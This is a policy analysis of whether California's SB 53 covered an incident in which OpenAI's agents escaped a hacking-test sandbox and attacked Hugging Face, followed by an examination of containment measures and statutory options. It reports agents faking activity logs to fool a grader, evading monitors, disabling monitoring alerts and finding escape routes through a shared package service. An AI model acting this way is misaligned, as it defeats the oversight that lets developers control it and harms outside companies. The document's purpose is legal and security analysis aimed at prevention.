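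The California Legislature seems to have had mainly released models in mind, since the act's findings describe incident reporting as a way to monitor "post-deployment impacts". But the act's definitions aren't limited to released models, and Cal OES's reporting form must include whether an incident was associated with internal use.

### How the Hugging Face intrusion fits the definitions

The weights category does not fit, because there is no public evidence that OpenAI's agents took or altered the weights of a frontier model. The loss-of-control category does not fit either. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but that category requires a death or injury, and nobody has reported one.

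The conduct fits SB 53's catastrophe category, but the scale does not. The listed events include a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model's evasion of its developer's control. SB 53 counts intangible property, so stolen code and data could contribute to the $1 billion threshold. But Hugging Face's known costs are far below that figure, and section 22757.16 excludes any fall in a company's share value.

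It seems a stretch to say that a foreseeable billion-dollar risk "materializes" whenever some harm of that kind occurs, even a small one, because that would make the $1 billion threshold almost meaningless for incident reports. A lawyer could still argue for this looser reading by citing the act's instruction that courts construe it liberally.

That leaves deception, the only category that requires no actual harm. The agents certainly got past OpenAI's controls, but it is harder to decide whether they used "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer." Exploiting a software flaw is not deception in itself, and neither is leaving messages for other agents on a service the developer could inspect. But the San Francisco news site Mission Local, drawing on METR's investigation, reported that agents faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI might reply that the agents were trying to fool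 the test's grader and not the company, but that distinction may not help it much, because the grader was OpenAI's own tool for checking what the agents had done.

OpenAI's best argument concerns the requirement that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The law does not specify what the risk must have increased from, so a reasonable official could decide either way. Hundreds of agents took administrator-level control of another company's computing clusters without a human directing them, which few people had thought OpenAI's models would do. But the agents were running with reduced safeguards, caused modest damage and showed no sign of heading towards mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss.

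The incident must also involve a frontier model. SB 53 encourages developers to report similar incidents with smaller models but does not require it.

If the deception category did apply, the deadline would depend on when OpenAI "discovered" the incident, another term SB 53 doesn't define. Counting from 20 July, when investigators found the Hugging Face credentials, the report would have been due by 4 August. But responders had seen agents getting into OpenAI's research network on 27 June. Counting from then, the report would have been due by 12 July, during the attack on Hugging Face.

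### The evaluation exception

Press explanations for why SB 53 did not apply are simpler, but they overstate the statute's exclusion for evaluations. In July, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Mission Local wrote in September that the reporting duty covers incidents "that happen outside of an evaluation".

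The exception for evaluations appears only in the deception category. If a model caused a death, the loss-of-control category would apply even during a test. Even for deception, the exception covers only "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". In context, "this behavior" means using deceptive techniques against the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring.

The exception makes sense for experiments designed to elicit misconduct. For example, researchers might leave a monitoring tool exposed to see whether a model switches it off. A duty to report every time it did would discourage the research. OpenAI ran a similar experiment after the intrusion, when it added tempting unauthorised targets to some of ExploitGym's hardest tasks. If GPT-5.6 Sol had deceived OpenAI's monitors in a test designed to see whether it would, the exception would probably have applied.

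The original ExploitGym was designed to test hacking ability, not whether agents would deceive OpenAI or leave the sandbox. OpenAI could answer that it had reduced the models' safeguards to bring out hacking, and that escaping a sandbox is hacking. But this answer replaces "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" with a much broader idea of misbehaviour. It also fits poorly with the phrase "outside of the context", since the agents spent days inside the systems of a company that had nothing to do with the test.

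So KQED was probably right that OpenAI had no duty to report, but for the wrong reason. If the exception were as broad as the press accounts suggest, legislators could fix the problem by deleting it. On the narrower reading, deleting it would achieve little, because most serious incidents still wouldn't meet the law's thresholds for harm or catastrophic risk.

The exception doesn't apply to some of the other incidents. The agents that began passing messages through OpenAI's package service in May were in training, and the first of them was trying to finish a spreadsheet task. In October OpenAI reported that internally deployed agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, as Boone notes in describing the attorney general's case. Those agents weren't being tested for deception either. The monitoring incident may be the closest match to the deception category among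 those known so far, although the question of catastrophic risk remains open. Whether OpenAI reported it to Cal OES is confidential.

### The hearing on 10 August

On 10 August 2026, two California State Assembly committees questioned OpenAI, Anthropic and Cal OES about the incidents. The committees had scheduled the hearing before the intrusion became public, and the Assembly's background paper was mainly about AI's effect on cyberattacks and the state's readiness for them. The exchange about SB 53 was short and left much unclear.

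Jonathan Snow, who runs the homeland security division at Cal OES, said that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for SB 53, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). He also said the state had learned of the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta from voluntary disclosures. His office had set up a secure portal for reports and begun briefing developers on their obligations after the incidents. When Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked whether the portal had received any reports, Snow did not answer yes or no, but said the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic.

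Snow did not say which threshold he meant. He was agreeing with an earlier remark by Bauer-Kahan, who had mentioned more than one. She had said that no company met the thresholds when the law passed, which sounds like a reference to computing power. She had then said that the law would cover a loss of control only if it could foreseeably kill or seriously injure 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. That is roughly the test for catastrophic risk, but a company would have to report a loss of control that injured even one person.

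If OpenAI's models fell below the computing-power threshold, almost none of SB 53 would apply to them, including the duty to have a framework. But OpenAI acts as though the law does apply, since it told Nolan in February that it was "confident in our compliance." Snow more likely meant that the incident was not serious enough. However, neither he nor Bauer-Kahan mentioned the deception category in their exchange, the one category where severity alone doesn't determine whether an incident qualifies.

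OpenAI published its technical report, and the outside researchers published their findings, more than two weeks after the hearing, so Snow could not have weighed what they reported about faked logs. Cal OES does not seem to have changed its view afterwards. In September a spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover all of an AI company's cybersecurity incidents. That is true, but it doesn't address an incident in which a company's own models attacked an outsider.

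OpenAI's witness, John Lindsay, declined to classify the incident. He said loss of control has both technical and legal meanings and offered to follow up when the investigation was complete. Anthropic's witness, Kyla Guru, said that one of the models in Anthropic's incidents was below the frontier threshold and that legislators should consider whether the threshold is too high.

Bauer-Kahan also criticized SB 53 more broadly, saying it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53" and that she saw "gaping holes" in what the state could learn about a serious cyberattack that caused less than $1 billion in damage. She thought the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more useful than anything SB 53 would produce. Her doubts carry some weight because she presented the bill on the Assembly floor in 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). However, she gave no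 example of a violation, and outsiders can't easily judge compliance because reports to Cal OES are confidential.

The attorney general's later investigation supports her point about information. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that Bonta's office opened the investigation in September and followed with a subpoena. The complaint alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and still refuses to give details of every incident. If this is right, the state still did not have a full list of incidents after eleven months under SB 53.

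### How legislators narrowed the law in 2025

The law's focus on actual harm was a late change. The July 2025 draft required companies to report the theft or unauthorised modification of model weights when it could lead to safety risks. San Francisco Public Press reported that an amendment on 5 September limited the requirement to cases that result in death or injury. The Assembly passed the bill a week later.

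Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, explained why the theft of a model matters before anyone is hurt. A stolen model may still have safeguards from its training, but whoever fully controls the weights can remove those safeguards with further training. A report made only after someone is injured is too late to help prevent that injury.

The Assembly committee's analysis attributes the amendments to an effort to address opponents' concerns. Besides narrowing the incident categories and cutting the maximum penalty, legislators:

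- dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030
- made companies' assessments of risk from internal use confidential, with only summaries going to Cal OES
- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections
- raised the revenue line for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

One amendment made the law stricter by lowering the number of deaths or injuries in the definition of catastrophic risk from 100 to 50. A spokesperson for Wiener said the amendments came from talks with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics, but Wiener's office could not tell San Francisco Public Press who made each edit.

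The whistleblower provisions in section 1107 of the Labor Code retain part of a broader approach. They define a critical safety incident to include unauthorised access to weights that results in property damage, even if no one is injured. But this definition only helps determine which employees are protected and does not create a duty to report.

Restoring the July wording on weights would not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, because the agents do not appear to have touched a frontier model's weights. The earlier draft mainly covered what might happen to a model. To cover July's events, legislators would have to add a category for harm that a model does to outsiders, or lower the level of catastrophic risk that the deception category requires.

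Governor Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law requires a yearly review by the state's Department of Technology, with the first due by 1 January 2027. But section 22757.14 limits the review's recommendations to three definitions: frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The review could address Guru's complaint about the computing threshold, but not the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, which probably kept the intrusion outside the reporting duty.

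The table shows how SB 53 treats the main topics of OpenAI's request and the incidents that prompted it. "Described" means that a large developer must cover the topic in its framework and follow that framework, but can choose its own measures.

| Subject | Status under SB 53 | Section |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a framework and complying with it | Required | 22757.12(a) |
| Sending Cal OES summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Required | 22757.12(d) |
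| Reporting critical safety incidents within 15 days | Required | 22757.13(c) |
| Securing unreleased weights | Described | 22757.12(a)(7) |
| Managing models that circumvent oversight in internal use | Described, for catastrophic risk only | 22757.12(a)(10) |
| Using third parties to assess risks and mitigations | Described | 22757.12(a)(5) |
| Specific controls, such as network isolation or limits on credentials | Absent | – |
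| Monitoring every frontier model in training or evaluation | Absent | – |
| Reporting a model's attack on an outsider when it falls short of the four categories | Absent | – |
| Notifying the victim | Absent | – |
| Independent audits | Absent | – |

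## What protection at each stage of development would involve

OpenAI's post named no security measures, and SB 53 leaves the choice of measures to each developer, so "throughout the model-development lifecycle" could cover almost any set of measures. The repairs OpenAI made to its systems after July are the best available guide to what those measures might be in practice.

### Theft, containment and detection

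People often run together three aims of AI security: preventing theft of the model, containing the model, and detecting and responding to a breach.

To protect model weights from theft by outsiders or staff, developers encrypt them, restrict who can open them and record who does.

Containment means keeping a model within the systems it has permission to use. It protects everything outside the model, including other companies' systems. The possible attacker is the model itself, which the developer started and gave a computer to work on.

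Detection and response are needed when one of the other two fails. Someone has to notice the failure, stop the activity, work out what happened and tell whoever was harmed. OpenAI does some of this voluntarily. In September 2026 it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour by its models over the previous six months.

OpenAI's cybersecurity request is about containing models, since its stated purpose is to stop them from getting around internal controls. Its monitoring request is about detection, and neither request is mainly about theft.

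Some measures serve more than one aim. Blocking a network connection stops a thief from sending the weights out and also stops a model from reaching the internet. But encrypting the weights doesn't contain a running model, because the developer has to decrypt them to run it, and an agent can break into another company without taking its own weights along. Likewise, a sandbox won't stop an engineer with a valid login from stealing the weights.

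Even before the incident, OpenAI did not clearly separate the aims. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated May 2026 and written to serve as the company's published framework under SB 53, states that models run in sandboxes "with restricted egress by default", meaning that outgoing connections are limited unless staff allow more. This is a containment measure, but OpenAI listed it under "Insider threats", next to staff screening.

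The importance of each aim also changes during development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, prioritizes sandboxes during research; alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use; and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale after release.

### Initial training

A model in its initial training run normally has no tools, so theft and tampering are the main concerns. OpenAI said in May that it encrypted unreleased weights in storage and in transit, required more than one person to approve access, and kept detailed logs.

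Another basic protection is minimal permissions, which means giving each person or program only the access needed for the job. An engineer who repairs the training software, for example, doesn't need to be able to download the weights.

Containment matters before training ends, because a rule that applied only to finished models would miss checkpoints. These are copies of the weights that developers save during a training run, and developers test some of them. A checkpoint that has tools is already an agent, even if months of training remain. It may also be less restrained than the finished model, since OpenAI notes in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that models in development may not have completed their safety training.

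### Reinforcement learning with tools

At this stage, the model gets access to a computer. Before July, OpenAI gave each run its own container, a walled-off set of files and programs, with tools such as a command line and a browser. Some runs had no internet access. Others could fetch web pages through a controlled internal service or install software through the package service that the agents later took over.

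Training involves so many attempts that even rare escapes are likely. If one attempt in 10,000 finds a flaw in the sandbox, a developer running a million attempts should expect about a hundred to find one.

Network isolation is meant to keep an agent that escapes its sandbox from reaching other systems. It partly worked in July. One agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked that attempt, but the agent then got out through the package service. OpenAI has since adopted two independent layers of network isolation for high-risk work, one at the sandbox and one around the larger group of machines. It has also barred such work from reaching the internet through other systems.

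Shared services need particular care because they connect sandboxes that should be separate. If a shared service can also reach the internet, a flaw in it may give every agent a way out. A developer can remove the service, give each sandbox its own copy, or let agents read from it but not write to it. Read-only access also prevents agents from using the service to leave each other messages.

Credentials, the passwords and digital keys that programs use, should be specific to one run and expire when it ends. Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared a single credential for the package service, and agents exploited a flaw to turn it into administrator access. Separate, short-lived credentials would have made it easier to trace the activity to a particular run and would have prevented agents from using old credentials they found, but they would not have fixed the flaw.

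Monitoring takes a lot of computing when models practise on this scale. OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing as running the monitored models. Smaller developers would find it harder to supply that extra computing.

Developers can also make a model less likely to try to escape the sandbox. A model has more reason to try when its task is impossible, so OpenAI is making wider use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task and stopping. Because this is a change to training, a law limited to cybersecurity might not cover it.

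### Capability testing

Hacking tests are the hardest to contain. Testers reduce the model's usual restraints and may also want to give it internet access, since real attackers have it.

In August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, beyond what their task required. It paused its riskiest tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute tightened limits on internet access, added real-time monitoring, and reassessed how it designs tests before resuming most of its testing. Redesigning a test can be the easiest of these changes. For example, if a task requires the model to look something up, the tester can put a copy of the relevant page inside the sandbox.

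OpenAI now applies its strictest security level to all hacking-related work, whichever model it uses. This seems sensible, since testing whether a model can break into computer systems is risky even when nobody expects the model to do well.

Regular security testing checks that the barriers are in place and work. Before each run, a developer can check whether the sandbox can reach an outside address, which should catch a mistake like the one that left Anthropic's test models connected to the internet. Finding unknown flaws takes a skilled attacker, and OpenAI uses its own models for this. OpenAI reported that its October post followed large-scale attacks on its training environment, in which the attacking agents escaped hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. These results are fairly credible because OpenAI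 had little to gain from publicising them, and they are good evidence that no single barrier is enough.

On 27 June, OpenAI's staff let the test continue despite an alert. Under the company's new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is probably the easiest of OpenAI's changes to implement, and it might have helped more in June than a better detector.

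Staff also need a technical way to stop a test, which is not easy when it consists of tens of thousands of agents. In August, OpenAI was still developing tools to halt every run of a given type at once and to end a run automatically if nobody answered an alert.

### Internal use

Full isolation is no longer practical once employees use a model for their own work, because that work involves the company's code and systems. An internal coding agent may be able to read private code, start experiments or change software that other teams depend on. It could destroy data, publish confidential information or weaken the controls meant to restrain it.

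Minimal permissions therefore matter more here. A developer might let an agent propose a change to important software but require a person to approve it. The developer can also widen access gradually. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that Astra-based models had to pass before broader internal use as coding agents, followed by a period of restricted access. OpenAI also monitored all internal use of Astra with tools.

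Tests before internal use will miss some problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff limited access to a model trained for long tasks. This access was in effect another test, using real work, and the model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more control before restoring limited access.

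OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. The company reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security restrictions on its own. But a developer that gave agents broad permissions and relied on monitoring to catch misuse would still be taking a considerable risk.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development for any model that reached the Critical level, "irrespective of deployment plans". But Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at that level, so the requirement had not applied to the prototype that did most of the hacking in July.

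### Release and updates

A released model can reach whatever its customers connect it to, such as their email, code or servers. Most of the systems at risk then belong to other people, and the developer's internal controls protect them only indirectly. Customers may also misuse the model deliberately. For the released version of Astra, OpenAI added monitoring that can stop a task in progress. ChatGPT users may then be able to review the action. OpenAI warned that the monitoring would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

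A company that keeps a model's weights private continues to protect them from theft after release. If it publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without its safeguards, and the company can't recall the copies.

Updating a model returns it to earlier stages of development. More reinforcement learning can give it abilities that the released version lacked, so old test results may no longer be valid. A requirement covering the whole lifecycle would have to apply again to each substantial update.

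### What OpenAI had before July and what it added

OpenAI already had some version of most of these protections. The table compares its arrangements before July with the changes it described afterwards, mainly in August and September.

| Protection | Before July | Changes described since |
|---|---|---|
| Securing the weights | Encryption, multi-party approval and logging | Encryption and tighter access for Astra's checkpoints |
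| Isolating the model's code | A separate container for each run | Sandboxes based on virtual machines for high-risk or untrusted code |
| Network isolation | No direct internet access for many runs, but indirect routes through shared services | Two independent layers, with indirect routes closed to high-risk work |
| Permissions and credentials | One package-service credential shared by many workloads | Shared credential removed in early July; fewer permanent permissions |
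| Shared services | Package service reachable from the sandboxes | Package service removed from research sandboxes; other services restricted or replaced |
| Security testing | Penetration tests, vulnerability scans and outside audits | Frequent automated attacks by OpenAI's own models |
| Monitoring reasoning and actions | Many large training runs and most internal coding, but not the July hacking tests | All training and testing with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
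| Authority to stop a run | Staff could let a suspicious test continue | Pause expected after a severe alert unless staff can show it is false |

The largest changes are in what the safeguards cover. OpenAI knew how to monitor agents and restrict networks, but it had not monitored its riskiest tests or closed the indirect routes out of them. The change in how it protects model weights is less clear. OpenAI had already said in May that it encrypted unreleased weights, and it has not explained how the checkpoint encryption it announced in September differs.

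The May framework also shows how little outsiders can learn from a general description. ExploitGym ran in sandboxes with restricted outgoing connections, much as OpenAI had described, but the description left out that the sandboxes shared a service with internet access.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That would have given staff enough time to prevent the breach by stopping the test. But this result, like those of OpenAI's other tests based on the intrusion, may not predict how well the monitors would work against a new kind of misbehaviour.

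### How a model in training could get software packages

Suppose a developer is training a model to write software, using 100,000 practice tasks. Most programs depend on packages, which are pieces of code that other people have published, so the model needs a way to install them. The developer could let each sandbox download packages from public sites, run a shared internal service that fetches them on request, or make a fixed offline copy in advance.

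| Method | Security | Cost | Research value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | Weakest, since the model can contact outside systems directly | Lowest | Every public package, including the newest |
| Shared internal service | Depends on one complex program connected to both the sandboxes and the internet | Moderate, mainly for maintenance and repairs | Nearly every public package |
| Fixed offline copy | Strongest, since the packages provide no route out | Highest, since staff must select, check and refresh the copy | Only the packages in the copy, but identical in every run |

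Open internet access is less valuable for research than it looks, because the model can look up answers instead of learning to solve the tasks. OpenAI says that most of the cheating it sees involves finding answers on public websites or in a program's version history. Limiting the connection to package sites helps, but those sites also accept uploads, which is how one of Anthropic's models was able to publish its malicious package.

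Before July, OpenAI used a shared service that kept sandboxes from contacting public sites directly and made installation more reliable. A developer can make such a service safer by restricting what agents may request and preventing them from storing anything on it. But the service still has to process requests from the model, and a model good at finding flaws has many chances to find one there. After OpenAI rebuilt its service in early July, agents got through it again within days.

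An offline copy closes that route, but it may lack packages that some tasks need. If 1% of the tasks need a missing package, the model faces 1,000 impossible tasks, and impossible tasks were one reason OpenAI's agents attacked the package service. Before training starts, the developer should run a known solution to each task inside the offline environment. If a solution fails, the developer should add the missing package or remove the task. Staff can add newer packages between runs, after checking them for malicious code.

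The offline copy is the best choice for a model that might find unknown flaws, despite the extra work. It also makes results easier to compare, because every run uses the same packages. A shared service may be good enough for a much weaker model. OpenAI removed the package service from its research sandboxes after the intrusion, and by October it was describing offline environments for training and testing its frontier models.

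### Contractors, rented clouds and smaller models

Some cases don't fit neatly into a developer's "internal" security controls.

When a developer hires a contractor to test a model, a common arrangement is to run the model on the developer's computers and its tools on the contractor's. This protects the weights, since they never leave the developer. But the model's commands take effect at the contractor's site, where the developer's network isolation does not apply. The contractor may notice an attack that the developer does not see, but have to rely on the developer to stop the model. The two would need to agree beforehand on who isolates the test, who receives alerts and who can end the run. *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance on the Australian government's cybersecurity site, could give them a starting point.

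A poorly secured test site can also endanger people unconnected to the test. The application that OpenAI's agents broke into on Modal was running another hacking test, and anyone could reach it without logging in. The agents then used it as a base to attack Hugging Face.

When a developer rents cloud computing, the cloud company is responsible for securing its machines and keeping customers' systems separate, while the developer decides what its own programs may do. Modal's own platform remained secure in July, but a cloud platform's security does not guarantee that a model running on it stays contained.

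A program with the right permissions can easily connect a cloud network to the internet through software. On 19 July, agents obtained such permissions and opened connections that potentially exposed some of OpenAI's internal systems to internet traffic. OpenAI has since added controls to stop workloads from changing their own network boundaries. A developer that rents its computers has to set such controls itself, since the cloud company usually can't tell which connections its customer intended.

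The last difficult case is a model that is good at hacking but falls below SB 53's computing threshold. Security measures tied to that threshold would have missed one of the models in Anthropic's incidents. OpenAI acknowledges that its SB 53 framework depends on legal computing thresholds, while its Preparedness Framework does not. Lehane has called for national rules based on capability.

A model's capability is a better guide to its danger than its size, but a developer can't be sure how well a model hacks without testing it, and that test is one of the most dangerous things the developer will do with the model. The developer can reduce this risk by running the first hacking tests of any capable model under strict containment, whatever its size, and relaxing the controls only if the results justify it.

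## Ways to write the requirement into law

A statute that listed particular protections would soon be out of date. The package service that OpenAI's agents exploited in July is already gone from the company's research sandboxes, and a rule about package services might not cover its replacement. Legislators therefore tend to write more general requirements. They can require a company to describe its practices and follow them, provide reasonable protection, meet a named technical standard, or undergo an independent audit.

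| Legal form | Who sets the bar | How the state proves a violation | How the rule keeps up with change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe and comply | The developer | Compares the developer's conduct with its own text | The developer rewrites the text |
| Reasonable protection | A court, looking at risk and industry practice | Shows, usually through experts, that a careful developer would have done more | "Reasonable" comes to mean more as threats and practice change |
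| Named standard | A standards body, or an agency that picks the standard | Checks the developer against the standard's requirements | Someone revises the standard, and legislators may have to adopt the revision |
| Independent audit | Whoever wrote the rules that the auditor checks | Uses the auditor's findings, or the lack of an audit | The auditor can change its tests each year, but not the rules |

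### Describing practices and keeping to them

SB 53 relies almost entirely on having developers describe their practices, and New York and Illinois have followed it. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, requires a large developer's framework to cover the same two subjects as SB 53: securing unreleased weights, and managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including models that circumvent oversight (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats both in nearly identical words. The cybersecurity provisions in all three states therefore protect only the model's weights.

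New York's RAISE Act originally had a stricter cybersecurity requirement. When the governor signed it on 19 December 2025, a developer's safety protocol had to include "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). She had negotiated an amendment with lawmakers that replaced this wording, and she signed it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the stricter wording will never apply to anyone. California also moved to a weaker requirement, though more slowly, when SB 53 succeeded SB 1047.

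A decent reason for this preference is what Ziosi and others, in a Carnegie Endowment report, call an evidence dilemma. A government that acts too early may lock in rules that don't work, but one that waits may leave people exposed. Requiring descriptions lets a government gather evidence before it sets firmer rules. But this argument is weaker for containment than it was in 2025, because the incidents of 2026 have provided a good deal of evidence about how containment fails.

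New York's law creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules, and those rules might require frameworks to include more detailed descriptions.

### What OpenAI could do without an amendment

OpenAI could bind itself without new legislation by adding its lifecycle protections to its published framework, which SB 53 would then require it to follow. Only an amendment would impose the same duties on Anthropic, Google or Meta.

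OpenAI's framework dated 28 May 2026 does this only in part. Its risk-assessment processes apply to released models and, "in some cases", to models in internal use. The security chapter has no such limit, but its stated purpose is to protect assets such as weights, training data and customer data from unauthorised access. The framework's only clear promise about containment is the sentence quoted earlier about sandboxes with "restricted egress by default". It doesn't say that OpenAI will watch for escape attempts during training, or specify when staff must stop a test.

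OpenAI put its newer rules in a post on 18 August, not in the document it published in May and designated as its framework under SB 53. These rules are stronger isolation, monitoring of every training run and evaluation with tools, and the 30-minute rule for severe alerts. In the same post, OpenAI promised to bring these safeguards together in its Preparedness Framework, a plan also covered in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But the Preparedness Framework is separate from the SB 53 framework. When it published the May document, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as covering "our internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements".

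If OpenAI keeps to that division, its best protections will be in the document that SB 53 probably doesn't make it follow. However, OpenAI also writes that the two documents "together describe" its practices, so the attorney general could argue that OpenAI must follow both. A materially false statement about catastrophic risk can also violate SB 53 wherever the company makes it. OpenAI could still settle the matter without the state's approval by moving a few paragraphs from one document to the other.

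OpenAI has a reason to hesitate, because under SB 53 a company that writes down a 30-minute rule takes on a legal risk that a competitor with vaguer wording avoids. The promise would also be less firm than a statute, since OpenAI could later rewrite it.

### A duty of reasonable protection

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), included a substantive duty. It required a developer to "implement reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" before beginning initial training. New York's original wording was almost the same.

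Reviving this provision would not give OpenAI what it asked for, because it covered only attacks by people who wanted the model. The protections had to keep people from getting into the model without permission, misusing it or making "unsafe post-training modifications", and they had to be strong enough to stop sophisticated attackers.

Other parts of SB 1047 came closer to requiring containment. A developer had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which included stopping training and every copy of the model under its control. It also had to take reasonable care to implement other measures against unreasonable risks of "critical harm". That term mostly meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, so the bill, like SB 53, did not cover an intrusion on the scale of the one at Hugging Face. Some further duties, including a risk assessment, applied only before a developer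 used the model for something other than training or reasonable evaluation, so they may not have applied to ExploitGym, which was an evaluation.

The advantage of "reasonable" is that nobody has to amend the law when models get better at breaking out. The disadvantage is that a developer can't know for certain what the word requires until a court decides. SB 1047 tried to narrow the uncertainty by listing considerations for judging reasonable care:

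- the quality of the developer's safety protocol
- how faithfully the developer followed it
- how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models
- how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risks.

The comparison with other developers would catch a company that lagged behind. But if every large developer let its sandboxes share a service with internet access, each could cite the others as proof that this was normal. The bill made the considerations "relevant but not conclusive", so a court could still find the whole industry careless.

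SB 1047 also required the safety protocol to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for the developer or a third party to "readily ascertain" whether anyone had broken them. SB 53 has no such requirement. OpenAI's sentence about sandboxes would have had trouble meeting that test because it doesn't say what the restrictions are or who may lift them. Legislators could add the same requirement to SB 53 without telling developers which controls to use.

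SB 1047 would also have let the attorney general seek injunctions and damages in addition to penalties. The penalty for a first violation could have reached 10% of the model's training compute cost if the violation harmed people or property or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The bill covered a model trained from scratch only if its training compute cost more than $100 million, so the maximum penalty for such a model would have been more than ten times SB 53's.

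### The EU's combination of duties

The security commitments in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) mix several of these forms. The Code is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act, as its drafting chairs explain in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. Its safety and security chapter is for providers of the most advanced models, and the chairs expected it to cover about 5 to 15 companies.

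Under Commitment 6, signatories promise "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for their models and physical infrastructure "along the entire model lifecycle", which is nearly the phrase OpenAI used in August. But the risks it addresses are unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft. Each company sets a "Security Goal" that identifies the attackers it means to withstand. It must then take the measures in an appendix or find alternatives that achieve the same objectives.

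That appendix treats the model as a possible attacker. Its part on insider threats includes "(self-)exfiltration or sabotage carried out by models". Self-exfiltration means that a model copies its own weights to somewhere the developer doesn't control. Signatories are to reduce this risk with sandboxes, "such as virtual machines and code execution isolation".

It is much less clear that the security commitment covers what happened in July. OpenAI's agents sent commands out through the network without moving their weights. A company could meet the self-exfiltration objective by blocking very large transfers, and an agent could still use a small connection to break into somebody else's servers. The word "sabotage" might cover the takeover of OpenAI's own package service, but the measure listed against sabotage is to check training data for tampering.

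Other parts of the Code are broader. Signatories must assess the risk of "loss of control", which the Code defines as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. They may continue development only if they judge the risks acceptable. Commitment 5 requires suitable safety mitigations throughout the lifecycle, and its examples include defences against a model that subverts its other mitigations. But these duties concern systemic risk, which is large-scale by definition, and the company decides which risks are acceptable.

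OpenAI's May document serves as both its framework for California and its public summary for the EU, and its four security headings closely follow the Code's appendix. This is presumably why its sentence about sandboxes appears, oddly, under "Insider threats". It also means that California can now enforce a voluntary European measure, at least against OpenAI.

A legislator who borrowed Commitment 6 would need to leave out the exemption for models less capable than some model that anyone can download. The exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than a free one. But it makes no sense for containment, because a model can break out of a badly built sandbox whether or not a better model is available online.

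The Code handles proof fairly well. A signatory that departs from a listed measure has to explain in a report to the EU's AI Office how its alternative achieves the objective, so the regulator doesn't have to work out for itself what the company should have done. But the report is due before the company puts a model on the market, so it might never be due for a research prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release.

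### Naming a technical standard

A statute could instead require compliance with a published standard. This gives developers the most certainty and makes violations comparatively easy to prove, but finding a standard that fits is difficult.

The obvious candidates for the law to cite address other problems. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND, is a guide to preventing theft. The EU Code mentions it as guidance against which companies can describe their security. Some developers could already build on it, because a sample framework from METR sets the third of the report's five security levels as a minimum.

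The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) covers more kinds of system. The government wrote this voluntary code as the basis for a global standard from ETSI, a European standards body. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* identifies that standard as TS 104 223, which sets baseline provisions for AI systems in general. The risks the government cites to justify the code include poisoned training data and indirect prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material that a model will read. In both cases an outsider attacks the model. A developer could use the standard for ordinary security, but naming it in a law would not by itself set a demanding test for containing a model that finds unknown flaws in sandboxes.

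A law requiring general security standards would have added nothing to what OpenAI already did. In May, the company described an information security programme aligned with ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and supported by SOC 2 audits, in which outside accountants examine a company's controls. Two months later, its agents got out through the package service. The standards and audits may well still have prevented other breaches.

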